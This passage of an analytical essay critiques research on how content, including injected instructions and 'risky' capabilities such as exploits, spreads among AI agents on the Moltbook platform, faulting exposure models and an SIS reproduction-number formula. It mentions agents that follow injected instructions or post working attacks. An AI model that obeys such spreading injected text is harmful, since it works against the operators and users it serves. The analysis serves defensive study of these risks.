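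Behaviour varied by model. Under identical conditions, adoption ranged from almost none with GLM-5 to almost all agents with GPT-5.4 and Seed-OSS-36B. The researchers' central evidence that structure determines which outcomes are possible is that the structure stayed constant while behaviour varied. But the structure was constant because they imposed it. The large differences in adoption suggest that an operator needs to measure the infection function separately for each model.

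The experiment was not designed to detect a critical mass. At least 25 per cent of the agents started as adopters, well above the 10 to 15 per cent at which the simulated groups tipped. About a quarter of the supportive agents outside the seed also started with a score above 50, so they counted as adopters before reading anything.

### Readers who never comment

The main weakness of the thread hypergraph as a model of document exposure is that it contains only agents that wrote something. If 500 agents read a contaminated post without replying and 10 per cent adopt its content, the post has infected 50 agents, but its hyperedge contains only the post's author. The 93.5 per cent of posts without replies may have had many readers or none.

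It is hard to estimate how many agents read a thread from its number of comments. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed about 185,000 active agents and found that upvotes grow sublinearly with discussion size, unlike on human platforms. If upvotes indicate reading at all, the number of readers per comment changes with the size of the discussion, so an operator can't estimate readers by multiplying comments by a fixed factor.

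The time window also separates agents that may have read the same text. If one agent comments at noon and another reads that comment and replies at three o'clock, they belong to different groups. Varying the window from 15 to 120 minutes changed the structural measures by less than 5 per cent, but even the longest window does not link a comment to an agent that reads it the next day.

Lu and colleagues describe a collapse in which one agent broadcasts to many who don't interact. This one-to-many exposure may be poor for building consensus, but it suits an instruction that agents need to read only once. A lack of bistability would then offer no protection, since simple contagion can grow from a single post.

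Whether one exposure is enough for an agent on Moltbook to adopt content remains open. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) identifies 10,323 cascades there, 97 per cent of them memes or other repeated text. The paper reports that each further exposure raises the probability of adoption by less than the one before, based on a logistic regression with a negative coefficient for the square of the number of exposures.

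This coefficient describes log-odds, and the predicted probabilities behave differently. If the regression uses a plain count of exposures, its coefficients give a probability of 0.75 per cent without exposure, 1.0 per cent after one, 3.2 per cent after five and 8.8 per cent after ten. Ten exposures add about 28 times as much as one, and the curve levels off only at around 20. That would look like reinforcement over the range that matters most in a small outbreak. However, the logistic form itself makes the curve steepen at low probabilities, and very active agents may both see and repeat more text, so the regression neither establishes nor rules out reinforcement.

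### Communities as the infected units

Zerhoudi and colleagues fit an SIS model to Moltbook without using thread groups. They searched posts for references to 47 capabilities, which they classed as benign (such as Python), dual-use (such as trading) or risky (such as exploits). In the model, a community becomes infected when one of its agents mentions a capability and susceptible again when the discussion stops.

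Their reproduction number, however, comes from counting agents:

R = 1/(1−f)

Of the 18,350 agents that mentioned any type of capability, f is the share that mentioned a given type at some point in the 12 days. The formula comes from the SIS model's long-run level, f = 1 − 1/R, but there f is the share infected at one moment. A cumulative share can only grow with longer observation, so the estimated R would rise even if the rate of spread stayed the same. For an outbreak without reinfection, the usual formula for a cumulative share is R = −ln(1−f)/f, which gives much lower values.

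| Capability | f | Reported R | R from the formula without reinfection | Reported R, 70% less transmission and faster recovery | Reported R × 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | 72% | 3.53 | 1.76 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Benign | 57% | 2.33 | 1.48 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| Risky | 21% | 1.26 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.38 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that their formula gives a value above 1 whenever anyone mentions a capability. A value above 1 therefore can't show that a topic sustains itself. With all 46,872 agents in the denominator, the estimates fall to between 1.09 and 1.39.

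The last two columns concern the claim that the spread resists suppression. The researchers state that a 70 per cent cut in transmission multiplies R by 0.3, which would bring R well below 1 for benign and risky capabilities, but their reported values stay above 1 in every case. For dual-use capabilities, the reported value after a 30 per cent cut is 2.01, which matches a 30 per cent reduction in f, whereas the stated rule would give 2.47. Reducing f cannot push 1/(1−f) below 1, so the apparent resistance comes from the calculation.

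The researchers shuffled the timestamps of the references 1,000 times to check whether agents influenced each other. Benign and dual-use references clustered in time more than chance would explain, but risky ones did not. A news event, or operators giving similar instructions in the same week, could also have caused the clustering.

Zerhoudi and colleagues say they measure awareness of a capability, not the ability to use it. An agent that warns a community about prompt injection counts as infected, as does one that posts a working attack. An agent that follows an injected instruction doesn't count if its posts never mention the subject. The estimates therefore describe how widely agents discussed a topic, and they cannot be used to set the adoption probability of a contaminated document.
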